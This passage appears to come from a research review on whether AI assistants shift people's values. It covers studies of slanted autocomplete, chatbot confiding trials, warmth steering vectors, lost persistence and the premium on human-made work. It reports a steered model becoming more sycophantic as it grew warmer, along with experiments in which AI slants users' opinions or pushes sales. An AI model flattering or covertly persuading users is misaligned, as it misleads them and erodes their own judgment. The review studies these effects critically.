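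Williams-Ceci and her colleagues told some participants about the slant before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither group shifted less than people who were told nothing. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment on AI sales talk, found that a debriefing reduced the share of people who kept the book they had selected by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the group. Keeping a book is a choice rather than a value, and some people may simply have wanted the one they kept.

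The warnings failed, so these influences didn't seem to depend on staying hidden, which makes them look less covert in Colburn's sense. But a participant can believe that an assistant is slanted and still think it hasn't affected her.

### From one session to drift

The experiments differ in what they measured and in how long they followed people.

| Experiment | People | What the researchers measured | Change relative to the control | Last measurement |
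|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | 200 | General value priorities | *d* = 0.37 to 0.51 | After the next task, with no reliable difference left |
| Teng and colleagues | 53 | Judgments of particular acts | *d* = 0.18 | After 14 to 16 days, *d* = 0.41 |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 | Opinion of social media | *d* = 0.19 to 0.22 | Same session |
| Williams-Ceci and others, as Dolan reports | 1,485 and 1,097 | Opinions on public issues | Nearly half a point out of five in the first experiment | Shortly after writing |

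Only the Reddit experiment measured values in the sense used here, and it is also the one where the effect disappeared within minutes. In the others, researchers had the AI favor one side. An ordinary assistant has no instructions to argue against handwritten condolences. If it affects how much people value writing them, it probably does so by making a draft easy to get, and none of these experiments tested that.

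A more direct experiment would ask people how much it matters to them to write a personal letter themselves, and why. Half would then write one alone and half with an ordinary AI assistant, with both groups spending the same amount of time. The researchers would repeat the questions that day and a month later. To test whether any change came from reflection, they could add a group that thinks about the letter for as long as the others spend writing it.

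A shift that fades within minutes can still matter if someone makes a decision during those minutes. Suppose the letter-writer asks a chatbot what to consider in deciding whether to write to a widowed neighbour that evening. It mentions the neighbour's grief and her own need for rest, and for a quarter of an hour her rest seems more important than usual, so she asks for a draft and sends it. Her priorities are back to normal by bedtime, but she has missed an evening's practice at writing letters. If this happens often enough, she could lose the skill without any lasting change in her values.

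Whether the shifts themselves could add up depends on how much of each one survives until the next conversation. Suppose every conversation moves her score by *s*, and a fraction *r* of the total shift so far remains when the next one begins. After many conversations, her score just after each one will settle at a distance from where it started of

*s*/(1 − *r*)

Rahman and colleagues found an *s* of about 0.4 points. At that value, if a tenth of the shift remains by the next conversation, the total levels off at about 0.44 points, so years of use would have little more effect than one conversation. If nine-tenths remains, the total approaches 4 points, ten times the effect of one conversation. This assumes that every conversation has the same effect, but people might respond less as they get used to the chatbot.

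The quick return in the Reddit experiment suggests that *r* is close to zero for someone who has one such conversation a day. But a conversation might have a small permanent effect in addition to the one that fades. A permanent effect of 0.01 points per conversation would add up to a full point after a hundred conversations, but an experiment with one conversation and 50 people in each group has almost no chance of detecting it.

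## Month-long trials of daily AI conversation

Two large trials have had people talk to an AI every day for several weeks to find out whether the effects of single conversations add up. Both are about confiding rather than letter-writing. Suppose the letter-writer has always rung her sister after a bad day. Would she still want to ring her after a month of telling a chatbot about her days?

### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

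Shi and colleagues ran their five-minute text chats in two experiments, the first with ChatGPT and the second with Claude. Before the chat, participants rated what they expected from an AI and from a human stranger, and said which they would rather talk to about a recent emotional experience. The researchers then assigned partners at random. The stranger was another participant who, like the chatbot, was instructed to be supportive and empathetic. After the chat, participants chose a partner for their next emotional experience.

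Of the people who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose to talk to an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning earlier choices or exposures affect later preferences.

Judging by the counts in the paper, most of the gap between the two groups seems to come from people who became more willing to talk to strangers. Among those who talked to a chatbot for five minutes, about 68% had already wanted an AI, and that share rose by only about two points. Among those who talked to a stranger, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The comparison is rough because the wording of the human option changed from "another participant" to "a human stranger".

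People's beliefs about their conversation partners also changed. After talking to an AI, they rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. After talking to a stranger, they rated strangers 1.2 points less judgmental than they had expected, but no more supportive. Those who had asked for a human and got one rated the support 0.7 points lower than they had expected. People raised or lowered their expectations depending on how the conversation had gone, which is consistent with learning.

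An earlier paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), also found that participants underestimated how much a chatbot would reduce loneliness. The study included a week of daily conversations.

### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results of the month-long trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned some participants a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others a non-personal topic, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The rest could talk about anything.

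Shi and colleagues analysed 981 participants' answers, from before and after the month, about whom they would choose for venting or talking about personal issues. Participants could tick more than one of four options: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, and no preference. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

The researchers scored these two choices separately. The final figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 8% of participants chose both. Someone could start choosing AI without ceasing to choose people, and the totals don't show how many participants started choosing AI, stopped choosing people, or did both.

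The changes depended heavily on the assigned topic.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The people who discussed non-personal topics spent nearly as long with ChatGPT each day as those who discussed personal ones, but their preferences hardly changed. People apparently had to try confiding in a chatbot before they became readier to do so, whereas Zajonc's work on mere exposure might suggest that familiarity would be enough.

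Comparing topics also partly makes up for the lack of a group that used no AI. Fang and colleagues found that participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but they warn that holidays or the season could explain this. The same doubt applies to the overall rise in choosing AI, but much less to the difference between personal and non-personal topics, because both groups were studied over the same month.

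A more serious problem is that the researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, after excluding hundreds who had missed daily conversations or surveys. The three groups also differed before the month of conversations began, when 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were of similar size, chance would seldom produce a gap that wide.

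One possible explanation is that people who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives dropped out of the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, and the personal group still had about three times the odds of choosing AI at the end. But that adjustment doesn't correct for the loss of people who tried confiding in ChatGPT, disliked it and left, so the effect on an ordinary group of people may be smaller.

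People were also more likely to choose AI afterwards if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or if they had often shared problems with it, but this evidence is only correlational. Validation may have made people more inclined to choose AI, or people who were already starting to like ChatGPT may have told it more, which gave it more feelings to validate.

A stronger preference for AI in personal matters did not always come with greater emotional dependence. Fang and colleagues measured this dependence, which covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. For the same amount of daily use, the personal group was slightly less dependent than the open-ended group, even though its preferences had shifted towards AI at least as much. Dependence was generally low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People who used ChatGPT for longer each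 day ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Four of the same researchers argue more broadly in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) that path dependence is stronger with AI than in human relationships, because AI support is always available and consistent, and because of the business model behind it. Their most direct evidence is this same trial, so the paper does not provide independent confirmation. The trial can't test the claim about availability, since everyone in it had ChatGPT. In the five-minute experiments, talking to a stranger seems to have changed people's choices more than talking to an AI did.

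### Making an AI warmer or colder

In a second trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI's manner affects how people come to feel about it. They varied how "relationship-seeking" a chatbot was. At one extreme, the chatbot jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have lived through things, and gradually discloses more about "itself". At the other, it is cold and formal.

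The researchers used Llama 3.1, a model from Meta whose internal workings are open to modification. As a language model processes text, it represents the text at each stage as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained another list of numbers, a steering vector *v*, on thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies. Adding *v* to the activations made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. During a conversation, the model's activations *a* at one stage became

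*a* + *λv*

The multiplier *λ* (lambda) sets the strength of the steering. Each participant got one of five settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Steering is harder for users to override than written instructions to be friendly. In simulated tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" greatly changed the manner of models that had only instructions, but barely changed that of the steered model.

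The model also became more sycophantic as it became warmer. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than participants experienced. Some of the apparent effects of warmth may therefore be effects of being agreed with.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, with an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who began the conversations, 91% finished, and dropout did not differ between the groups. The trial is much stronger in this respect than the one with ChatGPT. A separate study gave 1,506 people a single session and questioned them again about a month later.

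### Liking less and missing more

In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Over the month, ratings of the relationship-seeking AI fell by three or four points, and ratings of the relationship-avoiding AI rose by about as much. People found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

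The declining appeal looks like habituation in the narrow sense psychologists use. If it is, the appeal should partly recover after a break. One way to check would be to see whether ratings rise on Mondays, after a weekend without the AI.

People's attachment to the AI did not decline in the same way. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Those with relationship-seeking AI scored about 6 points higher on average. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer AI. Over the same four weeks, participants felt less and less understood by the AI.

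The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, which makes it harder to interpret. On the first three Fridays, participants could expect to have the AI back on Monday, but on the last Friday they were losing access for good. That might have made them sadder even if they had not become any more attached.

Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or stay to say goodbye to the AI. Staying took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% stayed. The odds of staying were twice as high as after a single session, though this comparison is only suggestive because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of them.

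At the end of the month, people with relationship-seeking AI rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than those with relationship-avoiding AI, after adjustment for their initial answers. This compares the two groups and doesn't measure how much anyone's wish for companionship rose. Talking about emotions instead of policy made a difference of 7.5 points. A single session made no reliable difference a month later, which is a reason to doubt that the preferences in the five-minute experiments would have lasted.

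Extreme warmth put people off. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were all highest at a warmth setting of +0.5. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, closer to that peak than the unmodified Llama was.

Kirk and colleagues drew a trend line through each person's ratings of how much they liked the AI, and another through their Friday sadness, which they treated as a measure of wanting. For 23.0% of people, wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers call this pattern a sign of dependency, in line with the theory that wanting and liking can diverge.

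Fewer participants showed both rising wanting and falling liking (23.0%) than chance would predict. Wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% would have shown both (0.68 × 0.41). The researchers also sorted people by the direction of each trend, so even a tiny rise counted as a rise. The percentage alone is therefore not evidence of a distinct group of people who are becoming hooked.

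The random assignment provides better evidence. For every 23 people given relationship-seeking AI instead of relationship-avoiding AI, about one more showed the pattern of wanting more while liking less. When the researchers compared emotional conversations with warm AI to policy conversations with cold AI, about one more person in every 11 showed it. So the AI's manner and the topic seem to push some people towards this pattern, but something else was responsible for it in most of the people who showed it.

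Relationship-seeking AI improved participants' mood immediately after a conversation, though by less as the month went on, and had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Ten minutes a day for four weeks may be too little to improve or harm emotional or social health.

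### When the conversations stop

Neither trial shows what happened to the daily users once they were free to stop, but Guingrich and Graziano (2025) checked this in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks later, they asked whether people had carried on.

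Only 22% of those who had chatted with Replika had used it again, while 62% of the others had kept playing word games. Of the 65 Replika users who replied, 6 were still using it. Most people randomly assigned a companion can evidently give it up easily. This is reassuring about habit, but less so about people who seek out a companion.

The trial also had a comparison group without a chatbot, and it found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and for someone to talk to than the word-game players, but the difference was gone by the third week. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, people who talked to a chatbot daily about social and emotional matters said they liked spending time with others, and liked it more as the weeks went by.

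These results seem to conflict with the ChatGPT trial, where the share of people choosing a human fell, but the questions were different. Someone can enjoy her friends' company more and still prefer not to discuss a personal matter, such as her divorce, with them.

The results may also depend on how good the chatbots were. In a three-week study from 2021, which Guingrich and Graziano also describe, people grew less attracted to a chatbot called Mitsuku and told it less about themselves. Four years later, GPT-4o had the opposite effect on people's preferences. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, so a trial with current models might find larger shifts. But Shi and colleagues got similar results with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, in their five-minute experiments.

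Many participants in the two large trials had used AI before. About half of those in the ChatGPT trial already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week, and a third of the UK participants had turned to AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. AI use may already have had its full effect on some of them before researchers took the first measurements.

### Learning or drift

If people in the ChatGPT trial were learning, their preferences should have changed quickly at first and then levelled off. A simple model shows why. Suppose someone expects a chatbot's support to be worth *m* and holds this expectation as firmly as if it rested on *k* past conversations. If each new conversation turns out to be worth *x*, her estimate after *n* conversations is

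(*km* + *nx*)/(*k* + *n*)

With made-up values of *m* = 4, *x* = 5 and *k* = 2, her estimate rises to 4.33 after one conversation, 4.78 after a week and 4.93 after 28 days. More than four-fifths of the month's change happens in the first week, whereas a habit that strengthened by the same amount every day would have made only a quarter of its change by then.

Shi and colleagues report the choice of partner only for the beginning and end of the month, so their results can't show which curve people followed. The one-point rise in expectations after five minutes fits the learning curve. In the other trial, participants' sense of whether the AI was more like a tool or a friend formed within a week and then did not change, which also fits. Their sadness at parting kept rising, which learning explains less well.

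Kirk and colleagues found that a month with relationship-seeking AI made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. The warm and cold versions were the same model and differed only in a number that the researchers had added or subtracted, so the warm version gave people no better evidence of consciousness. People's beliefs changed because of the model's manner, not because they had learned more about whether AI is conscious.

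Participants' beliefs in the five-minute experiments are better supported, because people are good judges of whether they felt heard. But the experiments taught them only about brief conversations. A woman who learns that a chatbot can comfort her for five minutes hasn't learned whether it can replace her sister, who remembers their father and might take a train to see her.

Learning also explains the rise in choosing AI better than the fall in choosing a human. Participants could tick both boxes, so someone who had discovered that chatbots are good listeners had no need to stop choosing a human. But in the personal group, the share choosing a human fell by ten percentage points. Participants may have ticked only their favourite, or they may have decided to stop burdening their friends, which is a reason they could state. Confiding in a person may also have come to matter less to them without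 their having thought about it, and only this explanation would count as drift.

Participants wanted more AI conversation even as they liked it less. This isn't learning, because by their own ratings they had less and less reason to want more. Nor is it a change in what they value, just as an addict's craving isn't.

A future trial could separate these possibilities by asking participants each week whether, if a chatbot and someone close to them would comfort them equally well, it would matter to them which one they talked to, and why. A person who had only learned that chatbots are comforting would give the same answer throughout, even as she selected the chatbot more often. A changed answer would suggest reasoned value change if she could explain what had changed her mind, but drift would be more likely if she couldn't, especially if the new answer lasted six months after she stopped having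 access to the chatbot.

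## Experiments on effort, enjoyment and human-made work

Researchers can ask people who are used to an assistant what it was like to do a task alone again. They can also show people the same piece of work with different labels saying who or what made it, to find out how much it matters to them that a person did. These experiments come closer to measuring the value of unassisted experience than a choice of conversation partner does, though most still measure something related to that value.

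### Going back to working alone

Wu and colleagues, in *Scientific Reports*, had people do one piece of writing with generative AI and then another task without it. The study included four experiments with about 3,500 participants, whose tasks included writing a Facebook post and drafting an email (Fortune, 2025). Participants' intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) fell by 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) report in *Made in the Image of the Creator?* that both changes were larger than among people who had relied on their own effort. The percentages describe average ratings, so they don't show how large the changes were compared with the ordinary differences between people.

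The team's explanation, as given in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, is that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the stimulating parts, and people notice a sharp contrast when they return to working alone. The team also found that working with AI reduced people's sense of control, which normally supports intrinsic motivation. But Dataconomy reports that people felt more in control once the AI was gone, just as their interest dropped, so a loss of control can't fully explain the drop. The contrast explanation fits better, and it suggests that people may find unassisted work dull after using AI without valuing it any less.

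Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and colleagues asked whether people saw their work as purposeful and significant, which is closer to a value. In the experiment, described in Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, professionals in human resources, communications and management did a writing task from their own field. Some wrote it themselves, some worked on their own ideas with AI, and some copied and pasted what the AI produced. According to beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, the sample was 269 and the team registered its plan in advance.

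Copying lowered people's sense that the work was theirs by nearly 20%, and their confidence and the meaning they saw in it by nearly 10%, compared with writing it themselves. When everyone then wrote a second piece alone, those who had copied the first still reported less confidence and meaning. People who had used AI to work on their own ideas differed little from those who had not used it.

Copying also raised enjoyment and satisfaction with the result by up to 29%, even though these participants thought the work mattered less. After the second piece, however, their satisfaction with the result was 21% lower than that of people who had written both pieces themselves.

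The drop in meaning is the closest these experiments come to showing a loss of value, but participants may have had a reason for it. Yin suggests that they saw the AI do the task well and felt that nobody needed them. A press officer who learns that a machine can write her press releases might sensibly conclude that it matters less whether she writes them. The letter-writer can't conclude the same about condolence letters if she never thought their worth depended on others being unable to write them. The experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, too short to show whether the loss of meaning would have lasted until the next day.

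*Beyond Performance*, a conference poster by Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), found a similar loss of meaning and ownership among 408 people. The loss was smaller among people who were very satisfied with their jobs. That would make sense if AI shifts weakly held attitudes most, a pattern Kanwal and Tran report for choices.

Feeling less ownership may also affect what people do next. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of goals that an AI had written for them, and those who felt less ownership were less likely to start acting on their goals. The letter-writer might similarly send an AI draft promising to visit the family and then not go. But the study's participants knew an AI had written the goals, and that knowledge alone may have lowered their sense of ownership.

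### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who have had help from AI give up more easily without it. In the first of three randomised experiments, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, with the answers already loaded, and then lost it without warning. The control group had no help. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

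The other two experiments followed the same plan, and the last one used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The table shows what people did on the final three problems, when nobody could use AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | *d* | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
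| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. People who were weaker at maths therefore tended to be dropped from the control group but kept in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI was available. The gap between the groups in solving problems fell by more than half, and the gap in skipping them was too small to distinguish from chance. The reading experiment, which also tested people first, did find a clear difference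 in skipping.

How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. The two groups had done about equally well on the opening problems, but participants chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for answers may already have been less willing to struggle with hard problems, and their scores on three easy fractions might not have shown this.

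Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people gave up. After watching AI finish problems in seconds, people may expect any problem to take seconds, so working alone feels slower than it used to. They may also have missed the chance to find out what they could do by themselves. Under both explanations, people find the task harder, as they would if they had lost skill, but not less worthwhile. Participants probably cared little about doing fractions unaided in an experiment, so they had little of that value to lose.

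### The same work under a different label

People can put less effort into a task even when they haven't used AI. In an experiment described by Brookings, a Washington think tank, participants judged identical slogans more harshly when they were labeled as AI-made. The label also made the task seem slightly less meaningful and substantially reduced how much effort people wanted to put in.

Experiments like this are useful because they keep the words the same. If someone rates a letter lower than an identical one because of the name at the bottom, she is responding to what she assumes about its author.

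Labels also affect how comforting people find a message. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a study in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers labelled the replies at random. People found the replies more empathetic when they thought a human had written them. But the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they found it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment with replies from both AI and humans. The AI replies were generally better at making people feel heard, but people felt more heard when they believed a reply came from a human. When the labels were accurate, these two effects cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by both.

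The apparent premium on human work may be largely a penalty on work known to be by AI. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, people read personal stories and rated how much empathy they felt. Without labels, AI stories scored 3.83 on average and human stories scored 4.01. With labels, the scores were 3.61 and 4.10. In another comparison, ChatGPT based each story on one that the reader had told. Without labels, these stories scored 4.30, higher than the human stories at 3.96. With labels, they scored 4.02 and the human stories 3.93, which was not a reliable difference. In both comparisons, the AI score was more than 0.2 points lower with labels, while the human score changed by less than 0.1. These changes are only a rough guide because the labelled and unlabelled ratings came from samples of different sizes.

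Art and other creative work show a similar pattern, according to the studies that Carson and colleagues review. People are generally poor at telling AI work from human work, but they like a piece less once they learn or suspect that AI made it. The effect is strongest among people who believe that creativity is unique to humans.

### What people think a human adds

People tend to value things more when they think someone worked hard on them, but research on handmade goods suggests that effort explains only part of the premium. Fuchs and colleagues found in 2015 that people preferred handmade products to machine-made ones partly because they felt the products contained the maker's love. This held even after the researchers accounted for effort, quality, uniqueness and price. Others have found that people prefer handmade objects even when they work less well than machine-made versions. The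 preference is strongest for things with symbolic value, and nearly all of a condolence letter's value is symbolic.

Some psychologists think that people treat an object as if it carried something of its maker. People pay more for a thing that someone they admire has touched, and less if it has since been sterilised. Carson and colleagues call this magical thinking, and someone who noticed they were doing it might reasonably stop. But a reader can value a condolence letter's connection to its writer without thinking magically. If a colleague of the dead man mentions how he used to hum in the lift, the widow learns that the colleague noticed him and has been thinking about him. If she then finds out that an AI assistant wrote the letter from an obituary, she loses that information, so it isn't superstitious for her to value the letter less.

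Carson and colleagues tested whether makers feel the same way about their own work. In three studies, they asked 651 people in the US and the UK to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. In the British study, people rated how much love each work contained on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.6 for work made alone and 3.9 for work made with AI. They also reported feeling more authentic when they worked alone (6.2 versus 5.0).

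Participants' intrinsic motivation was also lower with AI, but that gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much effort each work took. The gaps in love and authenticity remained. If that is right, people may lose interest in AI-assisted work because it takes little effort, while their sense that it isn't really theirs has some other cause.

The choice of projects could be that source. A man who paints his daughter's portrait himself and has AI design her party invitation will report more love for the portrait, regardless of how using AI affected his feelings. Carson and colleagues did not assign a task because they thought people wouldn't feel much love for one set in a laboratory. They tried to change how much love people felt for work they had made alone by having some dwell on what they had been passionate about and others on what had been routine. This made no reliable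 difference to love or authenticity, so the idea that love explains the authenticity gap still rests on correlations.

Another study in their review, by Hass and colleagues, found that people felt guiltier about using AI for emotionally meaningful messages than about writing them alone, because passing off the AI's words as their own felt dishonest. The letter-writer's initial shame may therefore have been about deceiving the families. If so, a line at the bottom saying that she had used an assistant would have removed it, and its fading is weaker evidence than it seemed about whether she still valued the writing.

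### Whether effort gives an activity its worth

University of Toronto psychologists Emily Zohar, Paul Bloom and Michael Inzlicht argue in "Against Frictionless AI" (*Communications Psychology*) that people have good reason to value effort. They think the greatest long-term harm from making tasks too easy may be psychological, because effort and struggle make learning deep, creativity genuine and relationships meaningful. They want to protect "productive friction", meaning manageable difficulty, and don't claim that convenience is harmful in general. Developments Today summarises the article in *The Friction We Need*. Ross (2026), in *The effort-reward mismatch*, makes the related argument that people have historically built knowledge by working against material, bodily and social resistance.

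The argument is too strong if it means that effort is good in itself. If two people send the same condolence letter, and one took all evening because her printer kept jamming, her letter isn't worth more. Hours spent remembering the dead person are different because they are hours of attention to him. An assistant that found the family's address would still leave the writer to do that remembering, while one that wrote the draft might not.

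A sceptic can reply that people are bad judges of what their effort was worth. In one version of this, which psychologists call the IKEA effect, people overrate things they have put together themselves, such as flat-pack furniture. If the letter-writer's attachment came from the same bias, she judged more accurately once she stopped making the effort.

This works for the bookcase, because he wanted somewhere to put his books, but not for Boyd's orienteers. One who took a taxi to the finish would miss finding the way, which is what she came for. The answer therefore depends on what the effort was for, and it can have more than one purpose. Someone who writes to a bereaved family may want both to comfort them and to spend an evening thinking about the person who died. The friction argument explains why she would lose something if she stopped caring about that evening, but it isn't evidence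 that using AI makes people stop caring.

There is also decent evidence that AI can make work more enjoyable without the harm that Liu and colleagues found. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI rated their enjoyment 0.58 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, an 11% rise that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). A week later, without AI, they scored 3.9 percentage points higher on a test and wrote somewhat better essays. Contractor and Reyes also cite an earlier experiment by Noy and Zhang, in which access to ChatGPT raised knowledge workers' enjoyment of a task by 0.47 standard deviations.

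These results may differ from Liu and colleagues' because people used the AI differently. In the second fractions experiment, most participants with AI asked it for answers. Among the undergraduates who used AI, 61% only worked with it, mostly asking it to explain things, and 9% only had it do the work for them. The 9% wrote much better essays than the control group in the first session, but no better ones a week later. Having AI explain gene editing also removes some effort, but the student still has to do the part that produces understanding.

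Other results on motivation are mixed. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching made students more motivated. But in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), nearly half of the developers disagreed that AI made their work more fulfilling, possibly because it does some of the hands-on coding they enjoy.

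AI might also serve people's values by freeing their time. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that several ways of dividing creative work between people and AI save time, although people can end up less satisfied if they are passive in the early stages. Whether the saved time is a gain depends on how people spend it. Contractor and Reyes make this point about students, who may or may not use a spare hour to learn something else. If the letter-writer spends her free evening with the bereaved family, she replaces one unassisted experience with another that she may value more, but if she spends it answering work emails, she loses the first without replacing it.

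### Whether the premium survives familiarity

If habituation reduces the value people place on unassisted experience, the extra value they place on human-made work should shrink as they get used to AI. The studies provide only weak evidence on this. Everyone in Carson and colleagues' samples used AI at least twice a week, and they still felt that the work they had made alone was more their own. So regular use doesn't quickly eliminate the distinction, though nobody knows how strongly the same people would have felt it before they started using AI.

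*Not Just Novelty* (2024) points the other way. It followed a small group of people as they got used to an AI system for writing hooks, the opening lines that draw a reader in. Their sense of owning the results rose from 4.28 to 5.21 out of 7. Some said they had become more involved in the writing and felt their hard work had paid off, which is a good reason to feel ownership. Two others did less of the work over time and still felt the hooks were theirs, which is closer to what the drift hypothesis predicts, but four who did less felt less ownership.

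None of these label experiments tested whether the premium shrinks after months of exposure to AI work, which is the most direct test missing from the evidence. Researchers could assign some people to use AI for personal writing and others to avoid it, then have both groups rate letters labeled as written by a human or by AI, once at the start and again a year later.

Researchers would need to look at both ratings, not only the gap between them. Suppose people at first rate a letter 6 out of 7 if they think a friend wrote it and 4 if they think an assistant did, and a year later the gap has halved. If the scores are now 6 and 5, people mind the assistant less but value a friend's letter as much as ever. If the scores are 5 and 4, they value the friend's letter less, which is what critics of AI fear.

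Even a fall from 6 to 5 could have occurred because people who have spent a year with AI may no longer believe the label. People already find a human reply less empathetic when they suspect that AI helped with it, and regular users have more reason than most to suspect this. They might value letters from friends as much as ever but doubt that a friend wrote the one they are reading. Researchers would have to ask them whether they believed the label before concluding that they had stopped caring who wrote the letter.

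Carson and colleagues raise the possibility that people will value human work more as it becomes scarcer. Society as a whole could value it more even as each regular AI user comes to value it less, if handwritten letters, for example, become highly valued mainly by people who seldom get one.

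## What earlier technologies did to preferences

People have lived with television, satellite navigation and social media for much longer than with chatbots, and chess players have had stronger computer opponents since the 1990s. None of these technologies is a close match for an AI assistant, but their longer histories include outcomes that a month-long trial is too short to show, such as habits that people keep for years while disapproving of them.

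### Habits that people keep and disown

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) distinguished habit from self-control problems as reasons why someone might spend a lot of time on social media. Habit means that using it today increases her desire to use it tomorrow, as in Becker and Murphy's model. A self-control problem means that she uses it more today than she would have chosen in advance. A keen runner may have a habit without a self-control problem, because she is glad that running today makes her want to run tomorrow.

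About 2,000 US adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day on these six. To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Almost anyone would cut back while being paid, so the evidence of habit comes from the weeks after the payments stopped.

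| Three-week period | Bonus group's daily use, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before payment began | 5 minutes less |
| During payment | 56 minutes less |
| First period after payment | 19 minutes less |
| Second period after payment | 12 minutes less |

The effect shrank by a little over a third between the last two periods. If it kept shrinking at that rate, only about two minutes a day would remain after another twelve weeks. So three weeks of lighter use weakened the habit for a while, but probably not permanently.

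To measure self-control, the researchers let a separately chosen random group set daily limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and nobody paid participants to set a limit. Someone with perfect self-control has no use for such a limit, because she can put the phone down. Yet in the final weeks, 78% of the group still had limits that would have restricted their original use. Over twelve weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

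Habit makes the self-control problem worse. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people without self-control problems would eventually use the apps for 48 minutes a day less, a fall of 31%. In simplified form, suppose each extra minute of regular use creates a desire for *m* more minutes. Giving in to temptation for 22 minutes a day then adds, in the long run,

22/(1 − *m*)

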